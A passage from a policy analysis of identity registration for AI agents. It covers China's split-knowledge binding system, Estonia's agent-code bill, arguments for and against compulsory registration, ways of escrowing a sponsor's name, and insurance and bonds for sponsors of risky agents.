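| IAL3 | Has a trained employee deal directly with the applicant, and collects at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint or an image of the face | In an attended session on site | The official in charge of the customs ministry's agent |

The last column is a suggestion, not part of NIST's guidelines, although GLEIF already asks for IAL2 from company representatives. Under the previous edition of the guidelines, an applicant could reach IAL1 just by typing in a name, so a registrar that advertises "IAL1" should say which edition it means.

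The levels apply to people, so the registrar has to look a company up in an official register, and even IAL3 can't show that the finance director has authority to commit the company. The levels also don't require witnesses or a public log, so a registrar could verify everyone's identity to IAL3 and still have an employee who secretly adds false entries.

### China's two-phase binding

A state office has some advantages over a private registrar because it keeps the registers that everyone else consults and can compel other bodies to produce records. China has designed a national system for agents around these powers. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in unusual detail, including many of its weaknesses.

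The description below comes from insiders, and outsiders can't check it by inspecting or reproducing the system. Shan works at the State Information Center (SIC), a government body that runs part of the system. Yifan He is the chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped to develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. Other authors work at the national internet registry, CNNIC, and at the office that manages data on registered organisations.

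The aim is to tie every enrolled agent to a real person or company without telling shops, platforms or other agents who that is. Suppose Ana lived in China and wanted to enrol her shopping agent.

In the first phase, SIC's app sends her to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service checks her face and runs a liveness test to rule out a photograph. It sends SIC only a confirmation that she is real and a "pairwise reference", a code for her that is specific to SIC. Another organisation using the service would get a different code, just as the boot shop and the railway got different pseudonyms under a personhood credential. SIC then issues her an identifier without learning her name. She does this once, however many agents she has.

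For a company, the system instead checks the organisation register of the State Administration for Market Regulation. He and colleagues fully describe only the process for individuals, reasoning that company identities are mostly public. It is therefore unclear how the system would establish that the person enrolling the freight company is authorised to act for it.

In the second phase, Ana installs SIC's connector on the computer where her agent runs. SIC registers the agent's public key, then issues a verifiable credential that links the key to Ana's identifier. The secret key stays with the agent. CNNIC gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. If Ana adds another agent on a separate connector, she must link it too, but she doesn't need another face check.

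When the agent orders boots from a shop that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that it has a verified owner. The shop checks the proof and keeps a record of it. The parties end up with different information:

| Party | What it has | What it can't tell alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference and Ana's name | Which agents are hers |
| SIC | The reference, her identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Who she is |
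| CNNIC | Each agent's address, public key and current location on the network | Who owns the agent |
| The boot shop | The order, and proof that the agent has a verified owner | Who the owner is |

He and his colleagues call this split-knowledge binding. The ministry's database holds only the names and SIC holds only the agents, so a thief would have to steal from both to get what a single database would expose in one theft.

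The procedure, also called a "binding ceremony", has fixed steps and clear roles. Unlike the root key ceremony, however, Ana's is one she completes on her own, with no independent witness or public log of what the agencies did. Shops therefore have to trust the agencies, which may be reasonable where people already rely on them for identity cards.

The face check will also wrongly reject some people, who then can't enrol an agent. Enrolment is voluntary under present law, but more people would be affected if more services demanded proof of a verified owner. He and colleagues note that face recognition has failed some demographic groups more often than others. The ministry decides how a rejected applicant can get another chance.

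### Tracing an agent

If an order turns out to be fraudulent, a legal authority can trace the agent in four steps:

1. The shop's record, or the agent's signature on the order, identifies the agent.
2. The authority compels SIC to hand over the pairwise reference for that agent.
3. The authority compels the Ministry of Public Security to look up the reference.
4. The ministry returns the owner's name.

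Even during the trace, SIC doesn't learn who the owner is and the ministry doesn't learn which agent prompted the request, so nobody notifies the owner through the system. Only the authority can link the agent to its owner.

The unpaid tyre dealer can't take any of these steps alone and would have to persuade a court or the police to do it, and it isn't clear that either could help. He et al. give breach of contract as one reason agents need to be traceable, but they also list tracing for civil disputes as an example of "function creep", the gradual spread of a power beyond its original purpose. If only serious crimes justify a trace, a dealer owed €30,000 in a commercial dispute may never learn who owes it.

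A trace can also fail to identify the agent that misbehaved. Ana's shopping agent can start sub-agents that share its connector and inherit its key pair and its link to Ana. Suppose it starts ten to compare prices, and one orders 40 pairs of boots. All eleven agents sign with the same key, so the records don't identify which of the eleven placed the order.

The shared key is good enough for finding somebody to pay, because every signature leads to Ana. But she can't use the signatures to work out which sub-agent to fix, and if SIC revokes the credential, all eleven lose it. Shops also can't hold a sub-agent to a lower spending limit than its parent, because the shared key makes the two indistinguishable. A careful owner would set up a separate connector for each agent that spends money.

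Some harmful acts leave no signature. An agent might damage a database through a service that doesn't require proof. Investigators would then need ordinary evidence, such as server logs, to connect the damage to the agent before SIC's records became useful.

### A split that depends on institutions

He and colleagues state that institutions, not mathematics, keep the two halves apart. The law forbids the agencies from disclosing their records without a valid order, but no technical control would stop an employee from complying with an improper one. A state that can compel both agencies can identify the owner of any enrolled agent, and they write that the Chinese state can do this.

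The two agencies are also less separate than they look. Both the Ministry of Public Security and SIC's parent body, China's economic planning commission, answer to the State Council. The ministry also runs the police, so police conducting a trace would have to compel their own ministry as well as SIC.

A cryptographic split would be harder to get around. Suppose a registrar encrypts Ana's reference with the secret number 12 and wants any two of three bodies to be able to unlock it. It chooses a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 12 + 5x. A court gets the value at x = 1 (17), the police get the value at x = 2 (22), and a data-protection office gets the value at x = 3 (27). Together, the court and the police can calculate that the line rises by 5 at each step and follow it back to 12 at x = 0. The court can't do this alone, because lines of every slope pass through its point. Real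 schemes work the same way but use remainders and much larger numbers.

He and his colleagues accept that such a scheme would resist abuse better, but they don't use one because it would require rebuilding the ministry's national identity service. The three bodies would also have to manage and replace their shares for years, and if two of them lost theirs, no court could trace anyone. The state would probably appoint all three, so the scheme would stop one body from acting alone but not a government that controlled two.

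Oversight is difficult for a related reason. Each agency may log its own part of a trace. SIC might record that it handed over the reference for an agent on 3 May, while the ministry records that it looked up a reference on 4 May. Nobody today can combine the two logs to confirm that both entries belong to one lawful trace, because whoever did so would hold both halves. He and colleagues suggest a body with the power to demand and compare both logs, but none exists. An easier first step would be for each agency to publish monthly totals. If SIC had handed over 40 references and the ministry had looked up 400 of SIC's references, somebody would have to explain the difference.

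Even without names, SIC can see that Ana's agents all belong to one person, because they share the same reference. It can also cut off all of them at once, which takes effect the next time a service asks for proof. SIC is supposed to do this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it. He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify, how Ana could appeal, or whether the block would cancel her existing credentials or only prevent new ones.

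### Did the system launch?

He and his colleagues planned a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. By early December, there appeared to be no public confirmation of the launch and no figures for enrolled agents or traces. They have promised to publish these figures eventually, although some may appear only as rough ranges because they are government data. They also committed in advance not to treat a low number of traces as proof of success, since it could mean that few people use the system.

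Several other Chinese schemes with easily confused names did start in 2026. In June, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported on national guidelines for connecting agents. Officials had issued more than 2,000 identity codes under those guidelines by July, according to *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). That count doesn't measure use of the SIC system.

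The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has its own identity network. It began a trial in Beijing and added Xiamen on 18 September, the Xiamen Daily reported in *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). By 9 October the network was accepting applications from companies, universities and developers, according to *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*, a notice in the Securities Times.

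Another platform, which CNNIC launched with Alibaba Cloud, relies on domain names, two certificates for each agent and a tamper-evident log, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* describes the registration process. The applicant selects an approved registrant, enters the agent's details, and proves control of a domain name by adding a line of text to its public records. The applicant also submits a certificate request for a key generated locally. CNNIC then conducts the final review and issues the identity certificate.

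The domain check is quick and works well, but it shows only that the applicant can edit the domain's records. A swindler could pass it with a newly bought domain that resembles the freight company's. Protection against this has to come from whoever approves the registrant and from CNNIC's review.

The closest match to the SIC system is an "agent identity registration and resolution platform" released on 4 November at a conference in Wuzhen. 崔 (2026), in *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”*, reported the release in Science and Technology Daily but did not name the operator or give usage figures. The platform may be the SIC system, released a few weeks late under a plainer name, or a different scheme.

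### Who vouches for the customs ministry's agent?

The inspection agent's owner is part of a state, so the anonymity that suits Ana is wrong for it. Under the SIC system, an importer who got a demand for documents would learn only that the agent has a verified owner, and an extortionist who had passed the face check could prove the same thing. A public authority's agent should therefore show the ministry's name whenever it demands something.

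Governments are still working out how to identify their own AI agents. In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said the American government had no unified system for this across agencies. His office planned to begin pilots in the autumn, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

In place of a board resolution, the minister can sign an order that names the agent and its key, lists its powers, puts an official in charge and sets an expiry date. The government can publish the order in its official gazette. An importer who receives a demand would find the gazette at an address that didn't come from the demand, look up the key and use it to check the demand's signature.

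A national registrar could make this easier by keeping all such keys in one place and verifying each ministry's officials in a ceremony. The registrar would belong to the same state as the ministry, so it wouldn't be much of a check on the government. But an importer who is mainly worried about impostors doesn't need an independent registrar, because the state knows better than anybody else which agents are its own.

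Independence matters more after a mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly holds a container of fruit for nine days, and the ministry then denies that the agent was its own. If the state controls the only copy of the register, it could delete the agent's entry. One remedy, modeled on the root key ceremony, is to bring in witnesses who don't work for the operator. An importers' association and an outside auditor could attend and keep their own copies of the log.

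The gazette is less useful to an importer in another country, who may not know where to find it or be able to read it. States solved a similar problem for passports. The chip in a modern passport contains digitally signed data, and a border officer's software has to decide whether the signing key belongs to, say, Brazil. Each state has its own root key, which certifies the keys that sign its passports. States exchange root certificates through diplomatic channels rather than relying on a world authority to sign every country's keys.

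The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, also runs a directory through which states share certificates. A state can publish a "master list" of the foreign root certificates it has checked and accepts, and other states can use the list if they trust its publisher. The border officer's software accepts the Brazilian passport because the officer's own government decided to accept Brazil's root certificate. If a country's key is compromised, other governments can stop accepting it without anyone's permission.

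The same arrangement could work for the inspection agent. The ministry's state would use its root key to certify the national registrar, which would certify the agent. The importer's government would put the state's root certificate on its list, and the importer's software would check the chain. The importer would then rely on a government it already deals with instead of a foreign website.

This would be harder with agents than with passports. Border officers do most passport checks, but thousands of private importers would have to check agents, so governments would need to publish their lists in a form that ordinary business software can read. A passport can last ten years, but the ministry may replace its agent or the agent's key at any time, and importers would have to learn about a revocation within hours. No government has agreed to accept another's agents, and He and colleagues say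 that neither mutual recognition agreements nor an international mechanism yet exists for agent identities. They expect states with strong legal safeguards to refuse tracing requests from states without them.

Even with such a list, the importer would know only which state stands behind the agent. A corrupt official with access to the real inspection agent could use it to demand the importer's documents on behalf of a competitor, and every signature would be valid. The importer should still call the ministry about any unusual demand. If the agent holds a container of fruit for nine days and the fruit spoils, the importer will know where to complain, but whether a foreign business can make the ministry pay depends on that country's law on claims against the state.

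## Whether registration should be compulsory and who may see the sponsor's name

Honest owners have a reason to register their agents, because they want strangers to deal with them, but swindlers have a reason to stay off the register. A tyre dealer who consults a voluntary register will therefore mostly find people who would have paid anyway. A government could make registration compulsory, but it would then have to decide who may see the sponsor's name. That decision matters most to individuals like Ana, since companies and ministries already appear on public registers.

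### Hadfield's case for a public register

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues that governments should require AI agents to register for much the same reason that they require companies to. Hadfield defines registration as a formal requirement that a government agency know about a person, company or product before they can legally take part in a country's economy. The United States has such rules for cars, pesticides and medical devices, but none specifically for AI.

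Her argument for agents goes roughly like this:

1. Markets work because people can enforce contracts and property rights in court.
2. To sue somebody, a claimant needs a legal name and an address for the papers.
3. Agents will increasingly act for days without their users, so the people they deal with won't know who the users are.
4. Private identification schemes bind only their own members.
5. The law therefore has to require a public record that connects each agent to somebody who can answer a claim.

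The conclusion holds whoever the law makes liable. If the user or the developer must pay for the harm an agent does, claimants have to find that person. If legislatures let agents own property and go to court themselves, claimants will need a record of which agent owns what.

The first step holds for €30,000 of tyres, but hardly anyone goes to court over €90 boots. The shop relies on Ana's card payment, and Ana relies on her card issuer for a refund. For purchases this small, being able to block an agent's key is probably more useful than being able to sue its owner.

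The second step requires only a contact who can accept legal papers for the agent's owner. A company gives the state the name of such a contact, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield sees this as a large part of what company registration achieves. Ana could similarly name a law firm as her address for claims. The dealer could then start a lawsuit against her without knowing who she was, though collecting the money would be harder.

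Hadfield's third step was partly a forecast. The agents available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's Operator, needed the user to enter a name and card details for every purchase. She contrasts them with an agent that could pass a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, by turning $100,000 into $1 million in a few months of selling things online. Such an agent would sign supply contracts, arrange warehousing and perhaps hire people, and everyone it dealt with would want to know who was going to pay. Agents now make some purchases without the user's involvement, so this step is stronger than when she wrote it.

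Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. The freight company and its hauliers can join the same private scheme and accept its rules, but a defence contractor whose network an agent misuses has not joined any scheme. Hadfield also worries that private schemes will split the market between them. But the contractor example supports compulsory registration mainly for agents that can harm strangers. The case is weaker for Ana's shopping agent, which deals almost entirely with shops that can turn it away.

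Hadfield would also use registration as an off switch. If everyone who deals with an agent must first check its registration, a government can make the agent commercially worthless by revoking that registration. She would do this to agents that break the law or whose training doesn't meet legal requirements. Revocation works only if the people dealing with the agent actually check.

### A duty on both sides

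Arbel and colleagues would require by law that any agent taking economically significant actions be registered through an A-corp, their proposed AI-run company, and present its credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, as banks have to check their customers. A business that didn't check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented a fake credential could face prosecution.

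They expect many businesses to demand credentials without any law, especially for credit and long contracts. They give four reasons why this won't be enough:

- a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to ask for a credential;
- an agent can lie about who stands behind it;
- some buyers and sellers both prefer anonymity, as on the Silk Road drug market;
- other businesses would rather not know, because checking costs money and might drive customers away.

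The pedestrian example is the best argument for compulsory registration, because market demand doesn't protect people outside the market. Lying agents are a reason to punish forgery, but a legislature could do that without requiring anyone to register. The Silk Road example seems to count against a legal duty as much as for it, because people already trading illegal drugs would probably not have verified each other's agents.

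Some businesses may prefer not to know who stands behind an agent. Suppose a marketplace takes a 3% commission, so it earns €900 on a €30,000 order. If one unchecked order in 1,000 goes unpaid and the law makes the marketplace cover the loss, not checking costs it an average of €30 an order. If demanding credentials would drive away 5% of buyers, the marketplace would lose an average of €45 an order in commission, so it would still do better by not asking. Arbel and colleagues say penalties must be severe enough to overcome the incentive to deal anonymously. In this example, making the marketplace pay for the harm would not be enough.

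A harder problem is how a business can tell whether a customer is an agent. Arbel and colleagues promise no new checks for people who buy things themselves. An agent could therefore avoid the duty by filling in a web form under a human name. If the law punished businesses for failing to spot such agents, they would ask every customer to prove that they were human, and Ana would face new checks even when she bought her own boots.

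### Evasion and missing credentials

The usual objection to compulsory registration is that criminals won't comply. That is true, but their agents may become easier to recognise.

Suppose 10,000 agents place orders with dealers, and 100 of them belong to swindlers, none of whom registers. If 30% of the honest owners register voluntarily, 6,930 honest agents have no credential. Only about 1.4% of the agents without a credential then belong to swindlers, so a dealer has little reason to refuse their orders. If a law gets 99% of honest owners to register, only 99 honest agents lack a credential. About half the agents without one then belong to swindlers, and the dealer should refuse their orders or ask for payment in advance.

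Swindlers would respond by finding straw sponsors. If 50 of the 100 managed it, swindlers would still run about a third of the unregistered agents, along with one in 200 of the registered ones, which is half the overall rate of one in 100. But a dealer who stops telephoning every new customer because the agents are now registered could easily lose more than before.

These benefits come from nearly everyone having a credential, whether or not a law requires it. Most website owners obtained certificates after browsers began warning visitors about sites without them, mostly without a legal requirement. A shop that wants to take cards has to prove its identity to its payment firm, even if no law requires it. Agents' credentials could spread in the same way if a few large marketplaces and payment networks insisted on them.

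Voluntary credentials tend to prove only what the services demanding them care about. The most common web certificates show only that somebody controls a domain name, which is enough to encrypt a connection to it. A shop might be satisfied with proof that an agent can pay €90, but neither that proof nor a web certificate would give the pedestrian the sponsor's name.

Compulsory registration is also hardest on small users. Suppose registering takes an hour and costs €20. The freight company wouldn't notice, but a student whose agent emails fixtures to a chess club would probably give up or ignore the law. An exemption for agents that spend less than €1,000 a month would cover the student and Ana, but it would also let a swindler avoid registering by splitting the tyre order among 31 agents. The law could apply the limit to each owner's total instead, but enforcing that would require knowing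 which agents share an owner, which is the information registration was meant to provide.

Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version covering only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure, or activities such as driving where strangers are bound to get hurt. They compare this to banks having to check customers more thoroughly than coffee shops do. The lighter version looks like the better place to start. The freight company's payments agent would have to register because it moves money. The customs ministry's agent should too, because importers can't refuse to deal with it. Ana could wait to register until a shop gave her a reason to.

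### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has come closest to putting agents on a state register of this kind, though it has since scaled its plan back considerably. On 17 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed creating "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent with a code could act for a person, a company or another organisation within defined limits. Michal wanted people to be able to use an AI assistant without giving it access to all their data and rights. For example, an owner might let an agent view data but not change it, or prepare payments only up to a certain amount.

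The announcement attracted foreign headlines about legal rights for bots. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes in a personal capacity that nearly all of this coverage is mistaken (*Built for Delegation*, 2026). He defends the plan as a modest extension of what Estonia already has.

Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code, which state registers, banks and pharmacies all use to identify the same person. The code isn't secret and appears on invoices. A thief who knows someone's code can't do anything with it without that person's ID card or phone and PINs. Estonia has built a system of delegation on top of these codes. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights that the company gave her. Ilves counts at least 191 separate permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone. Each one records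 who granted it, who received it, what it covers and, usually, when it ends.

An accountant can therefore act for a client without pretending to be the client, but an agent can't, because it has no code to put in the second column of the record. If it logs in as Ana, the tax office sees only Ana. Under the design Ilves describes, Ana would get a second code, probably beginning with 9, for whatever software acts for her. He calls it her digital twin. She could replace her agent every week and keep the code, much as a company keeps its registration number when it changes its staff.

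If Ilves is right, a country with good delegation records needs few new rules. Werbach's *Agents, Inc*, which considers law in general, proposes a registration framework because existing tort, contract and agency law can't close the gap alone. Courts need to be able to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and establish authority, and in risky cases there has to be money to pay claims. The two positions are closer than they look, because Ilves is describing a country that already has a code for everybody and a record of who may act for whom, which supplies much of what Werbach finds missing. Most countries would have to build both first.

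A single code for all of Ana's agents has the same drawback as a shared key, though, because the tax office couldn't tell which agent had filed a return. If the permissions belonged to the code rather than to each agent, her shopping agent might also be able to file her taxes.

The minister responsible for the bill is Liina Vahtras. In September she was still head of e-Residency, the programme that gives foreigners an Estonian digital identity. Vahtras (2026), in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, called for closing the "accountability gap" first. By October she was minister of economy and industry, and her draft was out for consultation. Pruul (2026), in *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах*, reported in the business paper Delovye Vedomosti that the government had allowed 12 days for comments and that practitioners, public agencies and lawyers were already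 criticising the draft.

The draft was much narrower than the June plan. Companies could no longer register agents, and each individual could register only one. The government would see how that worked before going further, according to the Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Registration would be optional. The code would go into a shared register, where the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for.

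Vahtras gave practical reasons. People already use agents to read their email, check their bank balances and compare phone contracts. An agent that books a flight may need the user's credit card details, which is a security risk, and she thinks the state should regulate such cases. But it isn't clear how a code would help here. Ana would still have to give her agent a card number unless airlines and card companies agreed to accept the code and a spending limit instead.

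Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, objected that registration wouldn't make an agent secure. He said an agent would also need a means of authentication and signing about as strong as an Estonian ID card, and that the country's overall security could fall if people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection. Vahtras replied that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and wouldn't give agents their own identities.

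Ansper's argument seems stronger. A code that appears in every transaction can't prove anything by itself, for the reason Ilves gives about personal codes, so a thief's agent could quote Ana's code as easily as her own agent could. The tax office can tell the two agents apart only if hers has a key. Estonia would then face the problem Ana had with her YubiKey, because an agent that works overnight can't wait for her to enter a PIN.

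The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November despite these objections. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that it would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. The stated aims are to show whether a person or that person's agent did something, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and connected to a specific person. Pruul reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. By early December there appeared to be no public sign of progress in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament.

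The bill as reported would show whether people want a code, but it would reveal little about compulsion because registration is voluntary. A swindler could keep using an agent without a code, and a shop could infer nothing from a missing code while most honest people also lacked one. The bill will not help the freight company's bank until companies can register.

### Registering the providers

US Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require the providers of agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law. A country has far fewer providers than owners, so an agency could examine each provider more closely. Owners such as Ana and the chess-club student wouldn't have to do anything.

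A register of providers would lead the tyre dealer to the software house that runs the agent, not to the freight company. The dealer could ask a court to make the software house identify its customer. But if providers had to supply only their own name and address to register, the software house might know its customer only by an email address and a prepaid card. The dealer would be much better off if registered providers also had to verify the identity of customers whose agents could spend money.

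Victims also have no separate provider to turn to in the cases where they most need one, because someone who runs a copied model on a rented server is their own provider and is unlikely to register. Registering providers would therefore work best for mainstream services, which usually have their customers' payment details anyway.

### Three ways to keep a name

Suppose Ana has to register. The registrar has checked her passport, and the boot shop can verify that her agent has a real owner. There are at least three ways to decide who besides the registrar may learn her name.

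The owner could control who sees the sponsor's name, in which case Ana would keep it in a credential on her phone and show it when she chose to. The state could hold the name in escrow and release it through some legal procedure. Or the registrar could encrypt it so that several bodies had to cooperate to decrypt it, as in the scheme that split a secret among a court, the police and a data-protection office.

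The table lists the drawbacks of each option for a victim with an unpaid claim, for a dissident who uses an agent to rent a server for a banned newsletter, and for the police.

| Who controls the name | Cost to a victim | Cost to a dissident | Cost to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | No name if the owner refuses | Little, unless services insist on a name | They have to trace the owner by other means |
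| The state | A court or an official has to agree to act | The government can find her whenever it wants | Some paperwork |
| Several bodies together | A longer wait, and more chances of refusal | Exposure if enough of the bodies cooperate | Delay, and perhaps a refusal by a body they don't control |

Victims can have some protection even when the owner controls who sees the name. The tyre dealer can refuse to deliver until the agent shows a name, and the owner then has good reason to agree. The dealer loses this leverage after delivery, and someone who never dealt with the agent, such as the defence contractor, never has it.

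Owner control may be worse for privacy than it appears. If showing a name takes one tap, shops will ask for it to use in marketing, and Ana will agree. Under the other two designs, a shop can have proof that a name exists and that a court could obtain it, so it has less excuse to ask. But a dissident is probably safest with owner control, provided that the registrar doesn't keep a copy of what it checked and that she can find a hosting firm that doesn't ask for a name.

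Arbel and colleagues compare escrow with the state to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and the bank knows whose it is. They say an agent's credential needn't reveal the person behind it in ordinary business. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that A-corps would publicly tie AI actions to known humans. They would have to choose between keeping owners' names private and making them public. A public list of owners would let a dealer check a customer in advance, but it would also let anyone look up a dissident.

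How much escrow helps a victim depends on when the law allows disclosure. If a judge can order it for an unpaid invoice, the dealer has a good chance of finding the owner. If it is limited to serious crimes, as may turn out to be the case in China, the register is no use to the dealer. Estonia's bill appears to be a form of escrow, since the authorities could look up the person behind a code. But a code that never changes also lets shops match their customer records. If the boot shop and the railway both record the same 11 digits, they can tell that they share a customer, and a single leaked delivery address would connect all her purchases to her name.

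Estonia's data tracker, a safeguard other countries could copy, shows people which state bodies have looked at their records. It now covers 22 databases, and agencies take part voluntarily. A bill the government approved in November would extend it to about 300, including those of the police and the internal security service, according to the Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack.

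If the tracker covered the register of agent codes, an official who looked up an ex-wife's agent would risk getting caught. It would protect the dissident less, because people under surveillance would be told only after the proceedings had ended, which may be too late for her, and a government that had decided to pursue her wouldn't mind her knowing. Still, she would eventually be told, whereas under China's system nobody notifies owners of a trace.

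Joint unlocking protects the dissident from one rogue official or agency, though how well depends on how many bodies must agree. Suppose three bodies decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of approving an improper request and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one. If any two of them can unlock a name, both error rates fall to 2.8%, which is better for both the victim and the dissident than leaving the decision to one body. If all three must agree, improper disclosures fall to 0.1%, but 27% of proper requests fail, so the dissident is safer and the victim is worse off.

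The dealer would also want to know that there is a real name to unlock. An agent could attach its owner's encrypted name to each order, along with a zero-knowledge proof that it is the name the registrar checked. Without the proof, a swindler could encrypt an invented name, and the dealer wouldn't find out until the court and the police had unlocked it.

Police forces tend to object to joint unlocking because of the delay. If an agent attacks a hospital's computers at three in the morning, the police would have to wait for a data-protection office to open before they could learn the owner's name. But they need the name only for the prosecution, which can wait until then. To stop the attack, they need somebody to revoke the agent's credential or switch off its server, and a registrar could revoke the credential without knowing who the owner is.

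Letting any two of three bodies jointly unlock the sponsor's name seems the best default for individuals, including for civil claims above some amount, perhaps €1,000. This is harder to run than escrow and requires bodies that really are independent. In a country without such bodies, owner control is safer for the dissident, and the tyre dealer should ask for payment in advance.

### Agent IDs as a tool of mass control

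A more basic objection is that agent IDs would give governments a means of controlling whole populations, whoever keeps the names. The argument has four parts:

1. people will do more and more of their shopping, banking and correspondence through agents;
2. every agent will have an ID that leads to one person;
3. every business will have to check the ID before dealing with the agent;
4. the government will be able to revoke it.

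Together these would let an official stop the dissident from buying a train ticket, without a trial and without sending anyone to her door. The official would rely on the same two features that Hadfield's off switch needs to make registration effective against swindlers: businesses check registrations, and the state can revoke them.

The first part is a reasonable prediction. In principle the dissident can buy the ticket herself, since the two-sided duty wouldn't apply to people acting on their own behalf. But that protects her only while railways keep a website or a counter that humans can use. Some bank customers have already lost their local branches because most people stopped visiting them. A law that made agents register could also require essential services to keep serving people who don't have an agent.

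Checking registrations creates a second risk, because it can reveal where an agent shops. If each shop asks the registrar whether an agent's registration is still valid, and Ana's agent buys something 40 times a month, the registrar gets 40 records of where it shops. To avoid this, the registrar could publish a signed list of all revoked registrations every hour, and shops could download the whole list and look up the agent themselves. Or the agent could carry a signed statement, no more than an hour old, that its registration is valid. In both cases the registrar doesn't learn where the agent shops, but a revoked agent may go on trading for up to an hour.

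The power to revoke is harder to make safe. It should at least apply to one agent at a time, so that a fault in Ana's shopping agent doesn't stop her from paying her rent. The design that Ilves describes makes this difficult because it uses a single code for everything a person's software does, and revoking that code would disable all of it. China's system gives each agent a separate credential but can block all of an owner's agents together. A legislature could avoid giving the registrar this wider power by letting it suspend an agent for only a few days and requiring a court order to suspend the agent for longer or to block its owner.

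Governments also need fewer names than they might ask for. A set of infrastructure proposals in AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, begins with IDs and registration, so that victims can trace harm to the people responsible. They then add "model deployment cards", which would describe how agents behave after release. If thousands of shopping agents started ordering the same boots twice, a regulator could learn this from a card and make the provider fix it without finding out who the customers were.

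None of this would restrain a government determined to abuse the register, since it could change the law that kept the names apart. The objection is therefore strongest where courts are weak, but it matters everywhere when deciding how much to register, because later governments inherit the list. A government could use a register of everyone's personal assistants to persecute people, but one limited to payments agents and ministries would be of little use for that. This is another reason to leave Ana's shopping agent off the compulsory list.

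## Insurance and bonds for sponsors of risky agents

Even a verified sponsor may have too little money to pay for the damage its agent causes. Suppose a verified two-person firm with $200,000 in assets runs an agent that controls the refrigeration in other companies' warehouses. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent makes a mistake and ruins $5 million of food and vaccines. If that happens, the owners of the goods can sue the firm and win, but they will collect at most $200,000.

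Lawyers call such a sponsor judgment-proof. The shortfall hurts the victims and also makes the firm less careful beforehand. For $10,000 a year, the firm could install independent thermostats that override the agent, cutting the chance of the loss from 1% to 0.2%. This would reduce the combined expected loss to the firm and its potential victims by 0.8% of $5 million, or $40,000, which is well above the price of the thermostats. But the firm can lose only the $200,000 it has, so its own expected saving is 0.8% of that, or $1,600. It would need $1.25 million at stake to break even on the thermostats.

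The firm also has too little reason to question whether to run the agent at all. With the thermostats, the agent costs everyone together $20,000 a year, of which $10,000 is for the equipment and $10,000 is expected damage. Without them, the firm itself expects to lose only $2,000 a year, so it will run the agent for any profit above that, although the agent does more harm than good unless it brings in at least $20,000.

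### Four ways to put money behind an agent

Liability insurance pays victims, but it can make sponsors more careless if the insurer doesn't inspect. Suppose the firm buys a $5 million policy. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $50,000 a year without the thermostats and $10,000 with them. If the insurer inspects the warehouses and offers the discount, the firm will install the thermostats, because spending $10,000 saves it $40,000. If the insurer doesn't inspect, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm has no financial reason to install them, not even the original $1,600.

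Like insurance, a surety bond pays victims up to a set sum, but the sponsor must then repay the surety, the company that issued the bond. The surety is in effect lending to the sponsor, so it mostly checks whether the sponsor could repay. It would probably refuse a $5 million bond to a firm worth $200,000 unless somebody richer guaranteed the debt.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for handling payments to agents, also uses two simpler instruments, escrow and collateral. In escrow, a third party holds a payment and releases it once the agreed work is done. Collateral is property that the sponsor hands over in advance and forfeits if it fails.

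| Instrument | Who pays the victim first | Who bears the final loss | Who has reason to check the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer, which loses money if the agent is unsafe |
| Surety bond | The surety | The sponsor, or the surety if the sponsor can't repay | The surety, mainly to see whether the sponsor can repay |
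| Escrow | The escrow holder, out of the held payment | Whichever party broke the agreement | Hardly anybody, though someone must check the work |
| Posted collateral | Whoever holds the collateral | The sponsor | Nobody, for losses up to the sum posted |

The tyre dealer would do best with escrow. If the freight company's agent had to place €30,000 in escrow before the dealer shipped anything, the dealer wouldn't need to know much about the company. But escrow holds only the price of the deal, so it can't pay for spoiled vaccines worth far more than the refrigeration firm's fee.

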